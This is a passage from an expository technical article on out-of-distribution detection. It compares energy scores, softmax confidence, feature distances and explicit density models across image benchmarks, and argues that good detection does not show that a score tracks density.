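These figures do not support Shah's claim that the energy score is "a meaningful improvement" over softmax. Both scores were close to guessing on cars, even though a car looks nothing like an apple leaf, and worse than guessing on flowers. The flower result is less certain because Shah's discussion gives the softmax AUROC as 0.58, which is almost exactly 1 − 0.415, so one of the two figures may have the direction of the score reversed.

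The same network's features contained more information than either score used. The distance from each image's features to those of its five nearest training images gave an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers. After margin fine-tuning, the energy score did better still, with an AUROC of 0.952.

Another of Shah's experiments changed only the loss and the way of scoring. The network had a separate yes-or-no output for each of the five classes, each with its own cross-entropy, instead of one softmax over all five. Adding a constant to all five logits changes this loss, because each logit has to match the log-odds of its own class. The largest class probability then had an AUROC of 0.751 on cars and 0.794 on flowers, with no unfamiliar images in training. This loss sets the constant from class probabilities and has no term for the input density, so the improvement came without fitting a density.

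There is less evidence for text. Li and colleagues tested a BART language model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar pairs was 96.3%. On pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, the energy score had an FPR95 of 95.0%, the same as a random score, and softmax confidence had 95.6%. The task is the same in both collections, so a classifier may well be right to accept SNLI pairs.

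### The earlier results

The newer figures look disappointing partly because the first ones were so good. Liu and colleagues reported that switching from softmax confidence to energy lowered the average FPR95 of their CIFAR-10 network from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose by much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%. On two of the six unfamiliar collections it fell:

| Unfamiliar collection | FPR95, softmax → energy | AUROC, softmax → energy |
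|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 → 8.26 | 95.65 → 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 → 27.58 | 91.37 → 94.24 |
| iSUN | 56.03 → 33.68 | 89.83 → 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 → 40.14 | 88.20 → 89.89 |
| SVHN | 48.49 → 35.59 | 91.89 → 90.96 |
| Textures | 59.28 → 52.79 | 88.50 → 85.22 |

On SVHN and Textures, as with EVA02-L, the energy score did better at the one threshold that FPR95 uses, while softmax confidence ranked random pairs of images correctly more often. The 18-point improvement in FPR95 applies to that threshold. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, energy improved both averages, lowering FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60% and raising AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56%. The Mahalanobis distance did better than either score there, with an FPR95 of 54.04% and an AUROC of 84.12%.

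Later tests on ImageNet showed that energy's advantage over softmax confidence depends on how different the unfamiliar images are. Burapacheep and Li report that a ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 89.92% with energy and 85.25% with softmax confidence on three distant collections. On NINCO, whose images are closer to ImageNet, the two were almost equal, at 79.70% and 79.95%, and energy had the higher FPR95, at 60.58% against 56.87%. The Mahalanobis distance, which was strong in Müller and Hein's comparison, had an average AUROC of only 61.63% on the distant collections.

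*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) also compared methods at ImageNet scale. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about a set of auxiliary images, did best on the standard small benchmarks but did poorly on the large ones. Scores sensitive to the magnitude of the features, including the largest logit and the energy score, did consistently well. Müller and Hein's later results make this advantage look less general, since their best score discards that magnitude.

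The untuned energy score often separates familiar from unfamiliar images far better than chance, especially when the two differ a lot. But its performance can change completely between two networks with the same architecture. Li and colleagues found average FPR95 values above 60% for energy and similar scores across 14 ImageNet networks.

### Scores that do model a density

Morteza and Li's results do not suggest that the better detector is the one closer to a density. If good detection were a sign that a score measures density, a score built from an explicit density should do at least as well as the ordinary energy score. Their Gaussian score, which is built this way, did worse on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 37.21% against 33.01%, but much better on CIFAR-100, with 57.03% against 73.60%.

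The joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, since one network supplies both a log density and a softmax confidence. Liu and colleagues list its AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, next to the energy score of their own ordinary classifier:

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model, log p(x) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Joint model, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
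| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The joint model's density was the worse detector on all three collections, even though its training had included a density objective.

The first and last rows use the same formula, but only the joint model was trained to bring the result closer to log p(x). The ordinary classifier still separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images much better. The networks also differed in other ways, and the joint model's sampler was too crude to fit the density accurately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. Even so, the result counts somewhat against the claim that the energy score works because it follows the density.

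Müller and Hein's results might seem to favour density. The Mahalanobis distance comes from a Gaussian model of the features, and scaling the features to length 1 made them look more Gaussian in most of the networks examined. Scaling also lowered FPR95 on 41 of the 44 networks. It made detection slightly worse on the other three, two of which already had well-behaved feature norms.

Li and colleagues found the opposite relationship when they kept the features fixed. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. The model fitted held-out ImageNet images progressively worse, while its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. The two results are compatible because scaling the features changes which information the model receives, whereas Li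 and colleagues changed only the quality of the fit. Their experiment is therefore the cleaner test of whether a better density makes a better detector.

### How an accurate density can fail

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that deep generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. For example, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Even the true density can be a poor detector, so such failures are not necessarily due to imperfect models.

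Li and colleagues give a simple case. Familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true density of the familiar inputs ranks numbers by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. A score that ranks smaller numbers as more familiar has an AUROC of 0.921, because the unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger. This score is the best possible detector for this pair, even though it is a very poor density estimate that rates −5 as more familiar than 0.

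As with the energy margins, the best detector scores an input by the ratio of its density under the familiar data, p(x), to its density under the unfamiliar data. That ratio cannot be determined from p(x) alone.

A point can also have high density without being typical. Suppose an image has 3,072 independent values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every value is 0, at about e^1536 times the density of a typical sample. Yet almost no sample looks like that all-zero image, because samples lie at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from the centre. A density threshold would still accept it.

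Some researchers therefore test whether an input is typical instead. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property is tested. For example, the all-zero image is at a highly unusual distance from the centre, but its average value is ordinary.

Density rankings also depend on the choice of coordinates. If x has density 2x between 0 and 1, then y = x³ has density 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which reverses the ranking. At x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, the densities are 0.4 and 1.6 in the first coordinate but 3.33 and 0.83 in the second. Only the scale used to record the inputs has changed. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) develop this argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The ratio of familiar to unfamiliar density is unaffected, as Li and colleagues note, because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor.

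Recording an image's brightness on a different scale multiplies its density by one factor per pixel value, and the product of these factors varies from image to image. The energy score can stay the same, because a program can convert the pixels back to the original scale before passing them to the same network. So even if the score were a log density on one scale, it generally could not be one on the other.

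The right level of detail also depends on what the user wants to detect. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a density that distinguishes breeds will be lower for dogs than for cats. That difference doesn't help a user who wants to detect other species.

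### The question a benchmark answers

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach measures something other than what the user wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different source. Scores based on logits measure whether the model is uncertain about which in-distribution (familiar) label to assign. Scores based on features measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training images.

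They support this with two kinds of error. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so it is reasonable for the network to split its probability between labels. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were often confident about striped textures that belong to no ImageNet class, and the scores separated these textures from familiar images little better than chance.

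The criticism is fair, but its strongest wording overstates what it proves. A score can be a useful filter even if it is based on the wrong question, as long as the answers to the two questions usually agree, as they often do for distant collections. Answering the question Li and colleagues prefer also requires an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs will come from, which a system's designer often doesn't know. The criticism is a stronger objection to interpreting the energy score as a density. The score of a photograph with several known objects can fall because the label is unclear, even if such photographs are common.

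A benchmark can show that one network's score separates one pair of datasets, either at one threshold or on average over all thresholds. Choosing a score from that result also assumes that a detector's effectiveness is a stable property that carries over to deployment, which *SABRE* (2026) describes as a recurring assumption. Müller and Hein's two ResNet-50s are enough to make that assumption doubtful.

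Detection benchmarks cannot show that a score follows the density, because they never compare familiar images with each other. Swapping the scores of a common photograph and a rare one within the familiar collection leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged, because the collection still has the same set of scores. A detector could therefore reach an AUROC of 1 while ranking all the familiar images in reverse order of density. To test whether a score follows the density, researchers need inputs whose relative densities they already know, such as samples from an artificial distribution, or clean photographs paired with noisy copies.
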